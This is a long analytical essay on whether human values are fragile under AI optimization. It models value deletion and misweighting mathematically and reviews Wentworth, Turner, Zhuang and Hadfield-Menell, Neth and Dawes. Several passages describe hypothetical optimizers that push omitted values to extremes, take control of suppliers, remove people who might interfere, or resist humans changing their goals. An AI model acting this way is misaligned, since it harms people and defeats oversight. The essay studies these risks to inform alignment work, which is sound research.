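An agent can lose more than nine-tenths of the attainable value only if it misjudges some outcome by more than 45% of that value, so a change that is small by this measure cannot be catastrophic.

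But a change is large by this measure if it leads to a badly wrong evaluation of even one reachable outcome. The rule that counts molecular faces as smiles is therefore far from the true values, although it agrees with them on every training example. Developers can learn from the result what would be safe, but not how to check every outcome that a superintelligence could reach, or whether their errors are likely to be small in this sense.

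### Is distance enough?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote in a comment on Grace's essay that nobody has a ready-made definition of distance between values. Two descriptions may be close when measured in human concepts but far apart in the terms an AI uses to represent the world, or the other way round. He allowed that value might not be very fragile when we measure distance in human concepts, but said it is definitely fragile under many mathematically simple measures.

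About a year later, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in a review of the essay and its comments that a measure of distance isn't enough to determine fragility. He described fragility as a kind of sensitivity, which also depends on the process that turns values into outcomes. Two people who use the same measure may disagree about fragility if one expects a single powerful optimizer to take over and the other expects many limited AI systems under human supervision.

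Turner's example is the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media. If society had already managed the effects of machine learning well, people might have given these systems less attention, and the same flaws in their training would then have done less harm.

Wentworth replied that he had left out the process on purpose. Researchers could work out once which measures make value fragile, then reuse the answer in many scenarios, each with its own measure. If one AI took over suddenly, the relevant measure would probably depend on which things that AI treats as similar. If companies run by AI competed for control, two outcomes might count as similar when they were equally profitable.

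Turner asked whether this still left out part of the process, and Turner and Wentworth found that they had defined the process differently. Turner had imagined changing one thing, such as an agent's value function, and counted everything else in the scenario as part of the process. Wentworth then proposed a version that Turner accepted, which makes the same comparison as the loss formula, *V*(*v*) − *V*(*w*). The process enters the calculation by determining which outcomes are reachable.

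Wentworth also sketched a simple model of when the loss would be small. Near the best outcome *v*, we can approximate the value of another outcome by

*V*(*v*) − ½(*λ*₁*d*₁² + *λ*₂*d*₂² + …)

Here *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the distances from *v* in different directions, and each *λ* (lambda) measures how sharply value falls in that direction. Moving 0.1 in a direction where *λ* is 100 lowers value by 0.5, while the same move where *λ* is 1 lowers it by only 0.005. A perturbation does little harm if the agent can only move in directions that people hardly care about. Wentworth warned that the model has a very long list of problems. An obvious one is that the approximation works only near the best outcome, while the usual worry about fragility is that an optimizer will end up far from it.

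Their agreement also leaves some of Turner's original point unanswered. He mentioned quantilizers, agents that choose at random from their highest-scoring options instead of always taking the best. A quantilizer and a full optimizer can share a flawed value function and be able to reach the same outcomes, but produce different results. To compare them, we have to specify how each chooses as well as what it can reach.

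### Which change does each claim need?

Most published claims about the fragility of human values concern one kind of change. Even if deleting one component would be catastrophic, changing the weights slightly might not be. The analogy to a telephone number, where one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, is weak evidence about either change. The broadest claims are the hardest to test because they include no way to measure a slight difference.

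| Claim | Source | Change it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Losing one of several components makes the future worthless | *Value is Fragile* | Deletion of an essential component |
| Losing sympathy, boredom or consciousness loses most of the expected value | *In Praise of Boredom* | Deletion of any one of the three |
| A species with much less boredom might mostly replay one experience | Yudkowsky's later version of the boredom example | Large reweighting of one component |
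| A machine that values smiles fills the galaxy with molecular faces | Yudkowsky | A boundary that is wrong in cases absent from the training data |
| Mutating a definition of happiness rapidly destroys its value | Yudkowsky, quoted by Carlsmith | Typical edits to a written specification |
| Losing a small part of the rules gives unacceptable results | LessWrong | Deletion of a rule |
| A minus sign produces the worst possible outcome | *Formalizing the fragility of values* | Sign reversal of the whole value function |
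| A non-trivial fraction of the values that AI systems would acquire is catastrophic | *Formalizing the fragility of values* | Errors that AI development actually produces, with a probability for each |
| Catastrophic value functions can pass strict tests of similarity | Cross and colleagues | At least one change that passes the tests |
| Intense optimization for slightly different values leaves little of worth by default | Carlsmith's general version | Typical slight changes, by a measure he doesn't specify |

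## When does leaving out one component cost everything?

The diner who ignored novelty kept either 1% or about 90% of the attainable value, depending on how novelty combined with quality. To find out when deleting a component loses nearly all the value, we can use a model in which an optimizer has limited resources and we choose how the components combine.

### Dividing one unit of resources

Suppose an optimizer divides one unit of resources among *n* components. Component *i* gets a share *x*ᵢ and has a true weight *a*ᵢ. The shares sum to 1, and so do the weights, which are all positive. Value is the product of the shares, each raised to the power of its weight:

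*V* = *x*₁^(*a*₁) × *x*₂^(*a*₂) × … × *x*ₙ^(*a*ₙ)

Moving a tiny amount of resources into component *i* raises the logarithm of *V* at a rate of *a*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ. If two components had different rates, the optimizer could gain by moving resources to the one with the higher rate, so at the best division all the rates are equal. Since the shares and the weights both sum to 1, each component's share *x*ᵢ then equals its weight *a*ᵢ.

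Suppose the components are pleasure, friendship and novelty, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The best division of resources gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, for a value of 0.36. An agent whose values omit novelty spends nothing on it, because that would leave less for pleasure and friendship. It splits everything between those two in the ratio 5 to 3. By the agent's own value function, the outcome improves from 0.49 to 0.59, but the true value falls to zero because one factor in the product is now zero.

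The weight of the missing component makes no difference. If novelty had a weight of 0.001, the best plan would spend a thousandth of the resources on it, and deleting it would still destroy all the value. That is hard to believe about most things people value, so we need a more flexible formula.

### How far can the other components make up for the loss?

Economists often use a formula with an extra number, *r*, that sets how easily one good can replace another:

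*V* = (*a*₁*x*₁^*r* + *a*₂*x*₂^*r* + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ^*r*)^(1/*r*)

At *r* = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, so a gain in one component can always make up for a loss in another. Compensating for a loss gets harder as *r* falls. The formula approaches the product as *r* approaches 0, and when *r* is very negative, the result depends almost entirely on the scarcest component.

Take ten components with equal weights. The best division gives each a tenth of the resources. After a deletion, the nine that are left get a ninth each. If *r* is positive, the share of value that survives is

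0.9^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is zero or negative, leaving out one component makes the total value zero. At *r* = −1, for instance, the formula divides by the missing component's share, which is zero, so the sum in brackets is infinite and its reciprocal is zero.

| *r* | Value lost by deleting one of ten components |
|---|---|
| −1 | 100% |
| 0 (the product) | 100% |
| 0.04 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 61% |
| 0.25 | 27% |
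| 0.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 0% |

By the one-tenth standard, deleting one of ten equal components is catastrophic when *r* is below about 0.044. With a hundred equal components, *r* would have to be below about 0.004, and at *r* = 0.1 a deletion would lose 9% of the value instead of 61%. A longer list of values is harder to write down in full, but each omission does less damage as long as *r* is positive, so complexity alone is not enough to make human values fragile.

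A weighted sum (*r* = 1) is the simplest way to combine the components, but it has an odd consequence. If one component has a larger weight than any other, the best plan under the *true* values is to put all resources into it and none into the rest. Anyone who thinks the best future would contain both friendship and discovery, even if an optimizer could convert one into the other at a fixed rate, implicitly thinks *r* is below 1. It could still be well above 0.044.

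The percentages in the table also assume that doubling all the resources doubles the value. Someone could rank every division in the same order but judge gambles by the square of *V*, and for them the deletion at *r* = 0.5 would cause a 19% loss. A 100% loss would still be 100%, whatever power of *V* they used.

### What makes a component essential?

A component is essential if the others can't make up for its absence. It can be essential even if its weight is small, as the example of novelty at 0.001 shows. A small amount of a component can also do a lot of good without the component being essential. At *r* = 0.5, giving the deleted component 1% of the resources recovers about half of the loss from deleting it, but an outcome with none of it still keeps 90% of the value.

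Deleting a component can also be catastrophic when it isn't quite essential. At *r* = 0.04, an agent with 12.5 times the resources could match the original value without the component. If nobody has those extra resources, the loss is 92%.

Consciousness is the strongest candidate among Yudkowsky's examples for a component whose absence would remove all value. On many ethical views, pleasure, friendship and discovery are good only if somebody experiences them, so adding more unconscious discoveries to a universe without experience wouldn't make it any better. Consciousness fits the allocation model awkwardly, though, because an optimizer would choose between conscious and unconscious ways of producing things rather than give separate shares of its resources to friendship and consciousness.

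Most people don't seem to treat contact with reality as essential. Someone who spent ten happy years with a partner who was secretly deceiving them has lost something important, but few of us would say those years were worth no more than ten years of unconsciousness. However, leaving out contact with reality damages several components at once, so the others may not be able to compensate.

It is harder to judge whether a future without novelty would lose all its value. A monk who repeats the same day for decades can have a good life, which suggests that other things can replace novelty within a life. But a billion copies of that life may not be worth a billion times as much. Yudkowsky's example works only if variety multiplies the value of the whole future, and people disagree about this more than about consciousness. I think only consciousness is clearly essential on a wide range of views.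 The case for novelty depends on how we value repetition at a scale nobody has experienced.

The answer also depends on how finely we divide the list of values. Suppose value is the product of two groups, each raised to the power ½. One group contains ten kinds of pleasure and the other ten kinds of knowledge, and within each group the members combine with *r* = 0.5. Forgetting one kind of pleasure then reduces total value by about 5%, while forgetting all ten reduces it to zero. Human values may well have this structure, with a few broad things we can't do without and many replaceable ways of getting each. If so, an error that removes "the enjoyment of music" is much less serious than one that removes "enjoyment", even though either could be listed as a single component.

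### A theorem about missing attributes

The allocation model requires a particular formula. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses much weaker assumptions. It describes the state of the world by *L* attributes, which correspond to components. It assumes that the human's utility *U* is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises, but doesn't specify how the attributes combine.

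A state is feasible only if a cost function *C* gives it a cost of zero or less. Raising any attribute raises the cost, so once the cost reaches zero, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum level. A robot starts from some initial state and changes the world continuously, passing through feasible states only. It maximizes a proxy utility function that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the robot's route, except that the proxy utility eventually approaches its highest possible level.

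Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, which would let it raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state would be feasible and would score higher, so the robot would not have finished optimizing.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth gives an everyday example of the process. A university department measures its research by counting publications. At first the count and the quality of the research both go up. But the staff have limited time, and eventually they flood the journals with variations of the same paper, because the count doesn't measure originality.

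Reaching the floor isn't always bad, since the floor might be high or the attribute might not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a second theorem, which gives a condition under which an omission is certain to be harmful. For every utility level *u*, however low, the set of states that the cost function allows and that are worth at least *u*, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Compact means closed and bounded, so continuing in any direction must eventually lead to a state that the cost function rules out or that is worth less than *u*.

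By the theorem, this condition holds if and only if lowering the floor of any omitted attribute can make the loss in true utility as large as we like. More exactly, for any utility level *u*, any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, optimizing the proxy brings true utility down to *u* or lower whenever that attribute's floor is low enough.

The proof extends the argument about floors:

1. Look only at the feasible states that are worth at least *u* to the human. Because this collection is compact, one of them has the highest proxy utility. Call it *s*.
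2. Starting from *s*, lower the missing attribute slightly. This is possible if its floor is low enough.
3. Use the room this frees to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state is feasible, and its proxy utility is higher than that of *s*.
4. The robot can therefore beat every state worth at least *u*. As it approaches the highest possible proxy utility, it has to leave all of them behind.

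For the other direction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that the set isn't compact for some *u*. They then construct a proxy and a path along which proxy utility reaches its highest level while true utility keeps returning to at least *u*.

They also give a condition that is easier to check. Utility and cost must both be sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, and raising an attribute must always cost at least some minimum amount per unit. The extra utility per unit of extra cost, which they call the attribute's sensitivity, must never rise as the attribute grows and must shrink towards zero. Either diminishing returns or rising costs can produce this.

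"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers give the system only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens when the system is given any other pair of attributes.

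The loss of value is smaller than the theorem might suggest. If none of the four attributes can go below zero, the best outcome sets each to 5, for a total of 20. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and drives the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1, which is 71% of the best possible value.

### How low can an attribute go?

The theorem applies even when the components' values are simply added together, while the allocation model produces a total loss only when *r* is close to zero or below. These results are compatible because the loss arises differently in each model. In the allocation model, a component can't fall below zero, so leaving it out causes a total loss only if the others can't replace it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an attribute may be able to fall far enough below zero to outweigh any gain elsewhere.

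Neth has an example in which this is easy to calculate. Suppose that value is happiness plus beauty, or *x* + *y*, and that the feasible states satisfy

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

In the best outcome, happiness and beauty are each about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An agent that cares only about happiness reduces beauty to its minimum. Neth sets this at zero, but we can also choose a different minimum.

| Lowest possible level of beauty | Happiness reached | Total value | Share of the best outcome |
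|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 64% |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 | 35% |
| −4 | 4.32 | 0.32 | 5% |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | Negative |

The last few steps, which lower beauty from −4 to −10, raise happiness by less than 0.01. The agent takes them anyway because beauty doesn't appear in its value function.

Deleting a component can be catastrophic even when it isn't essential, provided that the world can become very bad in that respect. For beauty, the worst case seems to be near zero, or somewhat below it if we count ugliness. But an agent without sympathy, which is on Yudkowsky's shortlist, might do worse than fail to help anyone. It would cause suffering whenever doing so saved even a small amount of resources, and the amount of suffering has no obvious limit short of the size of the universe.

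The floors explain one of Neth's two criticisms of the compactness condition. If beauty can't go below zero, an agent that starts from happiness and beauty of 2 each and cares only about happiness raises total value from 4 to 4.25. The condition holds, but people end up slightly better off than before. Starting from 3 each, the same agent lowers the total from 6 to 4.25. The theorem shows only that an omission would be disastrous if some floor were low enough, and whether one is that low needs a separate argument.

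His other criticism is that the condition excludes too much. It can't hold for any utility function that has a lowest possible level, and many reasonable ones do. For example, the product in the allocation model never falls below zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, even though deleting any component destroys all its value.

Neth illustrates this by using an S-shaped curve to squeeze the sum of happiness and beauty into a range between 0 and 1. The condition now fails, but the agent that ignores beauty still ends up in the same corner, which is worse than the best outcome. He counts this as a similar failure, although value falls only from about 0.999 to 0.986. The literature on proxies is mostly about whether a proxy makes things worse, which is a separate question from whether it makes them catastrophic.

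When the condition fails, an incomplete proxy may do no harm, though some omissions still do. Suppose that *x* and *y* can't go below zero, that *x* + *y* can't exceed 5, and that the true value is *x* + 2*y*. An agent that cares only about *y* puts everything into *y*, which also maximizes the true value. But an agent that cares only about *x* would get just half of the attainable value.

Neth's alternative condition is that the best outcomes don't have all the missing attributes at their lowest levels. If so, an agent that drives every missing attribute to its lowest level can't reach those outcomes. This seems right, and it covers the product as well as the sum. But the condition also holds at *r* = 0.5, where the deletion causes a 10% loss, so it too shows that there is a loss without showing whether it is large. These results also don't show how quickly the loss arrives, because they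 describe only where optimization ends. If somebody stops the agent early, it may have done only good.

Cross and colleagues extend the model to agents that value every attribute but trade them off differently from people. They show that such an agent can reduce value to a given level whenever an outcome that bad lies on the frontier, the set of outcomes where no attribute can be raised without lowering another. In the allocation model, the frontier includes allocations that give one component nothing. If people multiply the components but an agent adds them with unequal weights, the agent gives all the resources to the component with the largest weight, even though it values every component that people do. A complete list of components therefore protects against deletion but leaves other errors possible.

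### When do missing variables go to extremes?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a broader claim in an online discussion that Neth quotes. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system can affect, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, where people get what they asked for rather than what they wanted.

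Russell writes that missing variables "often" go to extremes. In the models above, they do so because they compete for resources with the variables in the objective, and because the agent always wants more of what the objective includes. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions the second condition. An agent that wants as many widgets as possible gains from taking over the world and devoting the universe to making them. An agent that wants exactly 15 widgets could apparently run an efficient factory, stop there and leave everything else roughly as it was.

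But a modest target may not keep an agent modest. Suppose the agent loses points according to the square of the gap between the number of widgets and 15. Its expected loss is then

variance + (average number of widgets − 15)²

An ordinary factory can bring the second term to zero, but the variance is harder to eliminate because deliveries are late and machines break down. The agent can always reduce it a little further by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers or removing people who might interfere. Its target is an ordinary number of widgets, but it may push other variables to extremes to be extremely certain of meeting that target.

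This argument holds only if the world is uncertain and the agent cares about small improvements in reliability. An agent satisfied with being 99% confident that the number is between 10 and 20 would have much less reason to take control of its suppliers. Russell's remark is therefore most reliable for objectives that can never be fully satisfied, including the value functions in the allocation model.

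### Components that survive being forgotten

A value left out of an agent's objective can still be satisfied if satisfying it uses no resources. Suppose people value keeping a promise never to rename a mountain. An agent whose objective omits the promise gains nothing by breaking it, because keeping it uses no resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this case out by assuming that increasing any attribute uses more resources. Without that assumption, their argument that omitted attributes fall to their minimum values fails, because lowering this one frees no resources for the others.

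The agent has no reason to protect such a component either. It might rename the mountain by accident, or dig it up for iron. Most things that seem to require no resources still use matter, energy or space that a powerful optimizer could use for something else.

A forgotten component can also survive as a by-product of the others. For example, a mind that still values learning may produce novelty without valuing novelty itself. In the case of ten equal components, every unit of resources the agent spends on the other nine might also produce a small amount of the forgotten tenth.

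| Amount of the tenth component produced per unit spent on the others | Value kept, product | Value kept, *r* = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 69% | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 35% | 0.01% |
| 1 in a trillion | 9% | Practically none |

With the product, deleting a component destroys all value only if that component is completely absent. If it still arrives as a by-product, at even a thousandth of the rate of spending on the others, the loss is much milder. The loss becomes catastrophic only when the by-product falls below about four parts in a trillion. At *r* = −1, one part in a thousand is already too little to prevent a catastrophic loss.

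In the world we know, pursuing one goal often serves other values as a by-product. A company that cares only about output still has some reason to keep its workers healthy, because sick workers produce less. But that reason lasts only while the company needs workers. If a machine can produce the same output with slightly fewer resources, a company that optimizes hard enough will replace its workers, and their health will no longer contribute to its goal.

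An agent that valued only discovery would likewise preserve some conscious experience while people were making the discoveries, but not once it had a more efficient unconscious method. Consciousness survives as a by-product only if it is present in the outcome the optimizer ranks highest, and its presence in ordinary cases is weak evidence of that. This is a case of extremal Goodhart. Novelty is safer if learning is impossible without it, because then no more efficient way to learn would leave it out.

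In these models, deleting a component is catastrophic only if the optimizer can gain by reducing it and the optimizer's other goals don't bring back enough of it. The component must also be nearly impossible to replace, or able to fall so low that the harm outweighs everything else. Consciousness plausibly meets these conditions if unconscious methods use fewer resources. Enjoyment of one kind of music doesn't meet them, whatever the rest of the value function looks like.

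### Remedies for an incomplete list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse what people could do if they can't list every attribute. Here they keep the compactness condition and also assume that utility has diminishing returns (*U* is concave) and that costs don't (*C* is convex).

One remedy is to make the robot leave the attributes missing from its proxy at their starting levels. If the proxy equals people's true utility as long as those attributes stay fixed, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that such a robot is hard to build, since it must avoid affecting many things that nobody has told it about.

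Another possible remedy is to let people revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, this doesn't help, because the robot could destroy a huge amount of an attribute missing from the proxy for a tiny gain in one the proxy includes, before anyone has time to react. Only switching it off immediately guarantees against a loss.

The result improves if the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces a missing attribute only when it can use the resources this frees. People should then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those that currently give the most utility per unit of resources. Small increases in the proxy then increase true utility. After a while the most sensitive attributes change, and people have to update the proxy before the robot goes too far. The robot must therefore work slowly compared with the people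 supervising it, and it must not interfere when they change its goals. Progress can also stop short of the best outcome, at a point where the most sensitive attributes are all equally sensitive.

Combining the two remedies does reach the best outcome. At each step, people tell the robot about only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and it holds all the others fixed. In the allocation model, for example, three components of equal weight that start with 60%, 30% and 10% of the resources give 79% of the attainable value. The robot learns about the components with 60% and 10% and evens them out at 35% each. This one step raises the value to 99.7% of the maximum, although the robot knows nothing about the component with 30%. If the robot hadn't held that component fixed, it would have taken all of the component's resources, and the value would have been zero.

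Limiting what an agent can do may also help when its goals are incomplete. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures incompleteness by how many bits a proxy carries about the true reward, without dividing value into attributes. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing the proxy causes a catastrophe unless the number of bits is astronomical. But for any number of bits, there is a proxy that improves on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The proof limits the agent with a penalty that keeps its behaviour close to a starting distribution, so it can use what the proxy gets right without reaching the extreme outcomes where the proxy goes wrong.

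## What does it cost to get the weights slightly wrong?

An agent can have a complete list of human values and still give some of them too much weight. The product form of the allocation model makes the cost of this easy to calculate. An optimizer with weights *b*₁ to *b*ₙ gives each component *i* a share *b*ᵢ of the resources, when the true weights call for *a*ᵢ. Dividing the value of its outcome by the value of the best outcome gives

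Share of value kept = (*b*₁/*a*₁)^(*a*₁) × (*b*₂/*a*₂)^(*a*₂) × … × (*b*ₙ/*a*ₙ)^(*a*ₙ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

Share of value kept = *e*^(−*D*), where *D* = *a*₁ ln(*a*₁/*b*₁) + *a*₂ ln(*a*₂/*b*₂) + … + *a*ₙ ln(*a*ₙ/*b*ₙ)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of proportions approximates another. It is zero when the two sets are the same and positive otherwise.

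Suppose again that pleasure, friendship and novelty have true weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 spends half as much on novelty as it should. *D* is 0.047, so the agent keeps 95% of the attainable value. An agent that knows nothing about the weights and spends equally on all three keeps 93%, while one that leaves out novelty keeps none of it.

### Why small errors are cheap

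Write each of the agent's weights as *a*ᵢ(1 + *e*ᵢ), where *e*ᵢ is the error as a fraction of the true weight. Both sets of weights sum to 1, so overspending on some components exactly matches underspending on others. For small errors, ln(1 + *e*) is about *e* − *e*²/2. The terms in *e* cancel, which leaves

*D* ≈ ½(*a*₁*e*₁² + *a*₂*e*₂² + … + *a*ₙ*e*ₙ²)

The loss is half the weighted average of the squared errors, so making the errors ten times smaller makes the loss about a hundred times smaller. The cancellation happens because, at the best division, spending slightly more on any component brings the same benefit, so moving a little from one to another changes almost nothing.

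The table gives exact losses for the case where all the true weights are equal, and half of the agent's weights are too high while the other half are too low.

| Error in every weight | Value lost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 99.5% | 90% |

These losses don't depend on how many components the value function has, and they are catastrophic by the one-tenth standard only when the errors reach about 99.5%.

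The same formula applies to gambling. Suppose someone divides all their money among the horses in each race, and horse *i* wins with probability *a*ᵢ. John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, showed in 1956 that their wealth grows fastest in the long run if they bet a share *a*ᵢ on each horse, whatever the odds. If they bet *b*ᵢ instead, their typical growth per race is *e*^(−*D*) times the best possible. Deleting a component corresponds to never betting on a horse that sometimes wins, which eventually loses the gambler everything. But the gambler's small errors compound, while the optimizer in the allocation model divides its resources only once. If growth is 2% below the best possible in every race, the gambler has about 13% of the attainable wealth after 100 races.

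The divergence is also much larger for omissions than for additions. If people value ten things equally and the agent leaves one out, all the value is lost. But an agent that adds a tenth thing people don't care about to nine they value equally wastes only a tenth of the resources and keeps 90% of the value. Someone unsure whether a harmless thing belongs on the list would do better to include it.

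### Deletion and reweighting at the same distance

We can compare a deletion with a reweighting of the same size. If ten components each have a weight of 0.1, deleting one lowers its weight by 0.1, and rescaling the other nine raises their combined weight by 0.1, for a total change of 0.2. Raising five of the original weights by 20% and lowering the other five by 20% also changes the weights by a total of 0.2. In the product form, the deletion loses all of the value, and the reweighting loses 2% of it.

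This comparison uses the sum of the changes. If we match the deletion and the reweighting by straight-line distance instead, each weight in the reweighting has to be off by a third, and the loss is 6%. If we match them by the largest change in any one weight, the contrast disappears, because every weight then moves by 0.1, which doubles five of them and deletes the other five.

The contrast also depends on how easily the components can replace one another. The number *r* measures this in the general form of the allocation model, where *r* = 0 gives the product and *r* = 1 gives a weighted sum.

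| *r* | Value lost by deleting one of ten equal components | Value lost when five weights are 20% too high and five 20% too low |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 1.0% |
| 0 (the product) | 100% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 3.8% |
| 0.8 | 2.6% | 6.9% |

As *r* rises over this range, deleting a component loses less value and changing the weights loses more. When components replace each other easily, the others can make up for a missing one, but the agent also reacts more strongly to a wrong weight. At *r* = 0, it spends 1.5 times as much on an overweighted component as on an underweighted one, and this ratio rises to 7.6 at *r* = 0.8.

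When *r* is above about 0.67, this reweighting does more damage than the deletion, although neither is close to catastrophic. Deletion is much worse than reweighting only if the components are hard to replace.

### When a reweighting amounts to a deletion

An error that is slight for most components can be large enough to remove one with a small weight. Suppose novelty has a weight of 0.001 and an agent stores its weights to two decimal places. The agent records novelty as 0.00 and ignores it. The same error of 0.001 would change a weight of 0.1 by only 1%. Errors of a fixed size can remove components, starting with those that have the smallest weights, but errors that are less than 100% of each weight can't remove any.

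In the product form, this rounding error destroys all the value. If the agent spent a trillionth of its resources on novelty, it would keep 98% of the value. Neglecting a component with a larger weight loses more. If one of ten equal components gets only a millionth of the resources, the agent keeps about 35% of the value, the same as when a millionth arrived as a by-product. This loss is serious but well short of catastrophic, even though the agent has abandoned the component by most everyday standards.

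A millionth can also be a lot. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so a millionth of them is at least 100,000, which leaves more room for friendship or discovery than people have ever had.

The result changes if a component needs some minimum amount to be worth anything. Suppose one of the ten is worth nothing until it has 9% of the resources. The best plan gives it 10%, so an agent that underweights it by a little more than a tenth loses all the value, just as if it had deleted the component. A fixed minimum, such as enough animals to keep a species going, becomes easier to meet as an optimizer gains resources, but a minimum share of the total does not.

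### When the outcome changes but its value hardly does

A small error in the weights can also transform the outcome while barely reducing its value. Suppose that value is a weighted sum of music and mathematics, with weights of 0.501 and 0.499. The best plan puts every resource into music. If the agent swaps the two weights, it puts everything into mathematics, and there is no more music. By the original weights, the value falls from 0.501 to 0.499, a loss of only 0.4%.

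This is an extreme case of the restaurant example, where a wrong weight for satisfaction turned the bistro into a canteen but left the owner only 4% worse off. A large difference between two futures is therefore poor evidence that one is much worse than the other.

For weighted sums, we can put a limit on the damage. Suppose that every weight is wrong by at most a fraction *e*, and that no component can count against an outcome. The agent's score for any outcome is then between 1 − *e* and 1 + *e* times its true value. It prefers *w* to *v*, so (1 + *e*) × *V*(*w*) must be at least (1 − *e*) × *V*(*v*). Rearranging gives

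*V*(*w*)/*V*(*v*) ≥ (1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*)

If each weight is off by at most 10%, the agent keeps at least 82% of the attainable value, and at 20% it keeps at least 67%. A catastrophe would require an error of more than 81% in at least one weight. These limits hold however powerful the agent is and whatever outcomes it can reach. Extremal Goodhart can't make things worse, because the agent's score stays within the same percentage of the true value even in extreme cases. The limits don't apply if harms subtract from the total, since a large benefit and a large harm may nearly cancel.

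### Curvature around the best outcome

Wentworth's approximation, in which moving a distance *d* in a direction of sharpness *λ* costs ½*λd*², explains why some small errors move the outcome a long way and others barely move it. Suppose that the agent's value function adds a slight slope *g* in one such direction, so that each unit of movement seems to be worth *g* more than it is. The agent keeps moving until the true fall in value cancels the imagined gain, which happens at

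*d* = *g*/*λ*

The loss is then *g*²/(2*λ*).

With a slope of 0.1, the agent moves 0.001 and loses 0.00005 if *λ* is 100, but moves 0.1 and loses 0.005 if *λ* is 1. The agent loses less by moving a given distance in a flatter direction, but the same slope moves it so much further that it loses more overall. A weighted sum has no curvature, so even the slightest wrong slope sends the agent as far as its resources allow.

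The smooth bowl in *Formalizing the fragility of values* is a convex loss function, and small errors barely move its lowest point. But a loss function that is just a weighted sum is also convex, and a small error can move its optimum from all music to all mathematics. Only the loss at the optimum has to stay close to what it was. The optimum's location also stays close if the function curves enough around it.

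The product form curves in this way. As a share of the attainable value, *λ* for component *i* is 1/*a*ᵢ, and the distance moved is *b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ. Allocating 0.01 too much or too little to a component with a weight of 0.02 therefore loses 25 times as much value as the same error on a component with a weight of 0.5. Small components are the most sensitive to errors of a fixed size, even when the error isn't big enough to delete them.

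For the product form with ten equal components, Wentworth's approximation predicts that deleting one component causes a loss of about 6%, but the true loss is 100%. The approximation is accurate for small errors near the best weights, but it misses the collapse when a component drops to zero. Developers who tested many slight errors and found them all harmless would therefore have learned very little about deletion.

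### What happens with real weights?

Psychologists have studied crude weights for decades, mostly by predicting things like students' grades. Robyn Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, took five studies in which people had predicted a measurable result from several pieces of information. For each study, they built 10,000 formulas that put every piece of information on a common scale, counted it in the right direction, and gave it a random weight.

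*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares their average performance with that of human judges, equal weights and the best possible weights. The numbers are correlations with the true result, where 1 is perfect prediction.

| What was predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
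| Illinois students' grades, by judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same kind of grades, by judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Equal weights reached 74% to 100% of the best possible correlation, and random weights reached 65% to 87%. The experimenters valued the ellipses by multiplying pairs of characteristics, such as size and greyness, and adding the results. A simple sum of the characteristics still predicted those values almost perfectly.

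Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", a phrase he credits to von Winterfeldt and Edwards. Weights close to the best ones give almost the same predictions, much as small errors in the allocation model do almost no harm. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) defends this insensitivity against critics who considered it a curse, because it lets people choose whichever formula is cheapest and easiest to use.

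Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". This resembles the distinction between deleting a component of human values and misjudging its weight. But they varied only the weights, so their results don't measure how much worse predictions get when an important variable is left out. Every weight in the formulas also had the right sign, and Dawes doesn't claim that predictions would stay accurate if a sign were changed.

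### Choosing one option instead of predicting many

An optimizer has to choose one outcome rather than predict how good every outcome is, and the same error can affect the two tasks differently. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, points out that students with high test scores tend to have high grades too, so most weights rank them in roughly the same order. But an optimizer can reject an option that is worse than another in every respect without using weights. It has to choose among the remaining options, where more of one good thing usually means less of another, so disagreements about weights matter most.

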